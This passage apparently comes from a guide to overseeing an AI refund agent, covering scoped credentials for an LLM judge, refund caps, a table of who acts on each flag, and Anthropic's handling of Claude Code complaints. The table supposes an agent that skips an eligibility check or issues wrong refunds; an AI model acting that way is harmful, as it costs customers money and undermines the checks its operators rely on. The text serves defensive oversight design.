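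The judge's read-only credentials for the ledger should cover only the records it needs and expire soon after it finishes. Crane's company had misunderstood what its token could do, so the shop should try to issue a refund with the judge's credentials in a test copy of the payment service and confirm that the attempt fails.

The same caution applies to the agent, although it needs permission to issue refunds. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access, and one gave its agent the same permissions as the user it was helping. The shop could set a maximum refund and have the payment service refuse any refund that hasn't passed an eligibility check, so that the agent could no longer make that mistake however the model behaved.

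### Who acts on a flag

A flag is useful only if someone is responsible for handling it. When a conversation still scores badly after an automatic repair attempt, Shopify sends it to Toloka's reviewers. Toloka also watches for sudden increases in merchants' complaints after an update and reports them to the Shopify team in charge of the feature. At Anthropic, a central team maintains the evaluation software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks.

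The shop might divide the work like this:

| Flag | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger shows a wrong refund | Payments staff | Correct the payment and tell the customer |
| The agent skipped a check, but the refund was right | The agent's developers | Fix the agent and keep the run as a permanent test |
| The same serious fault appears in many runs | The engineer on call | Pause refunds or restore the previous version |
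| The judge and a reviewer disagree | The rubric's owner | Have a second expert grade the run |
| The payment service timed out | The infrastructure team | Find out whether the refund went through |

The engineer on call needs the authority to pause refunds without waiting for a meeting. At 10,000 runs a day, a fault in 5% of runs affects about 20 more customers every hour.

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 but didn't fix the last of the three problems until 20 April. The changes behind them had affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. A complaint form that attaches the run's identifier would give the shop's developers such an example with each complaint, because they could open the trajectory and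 compare it with the ledger.
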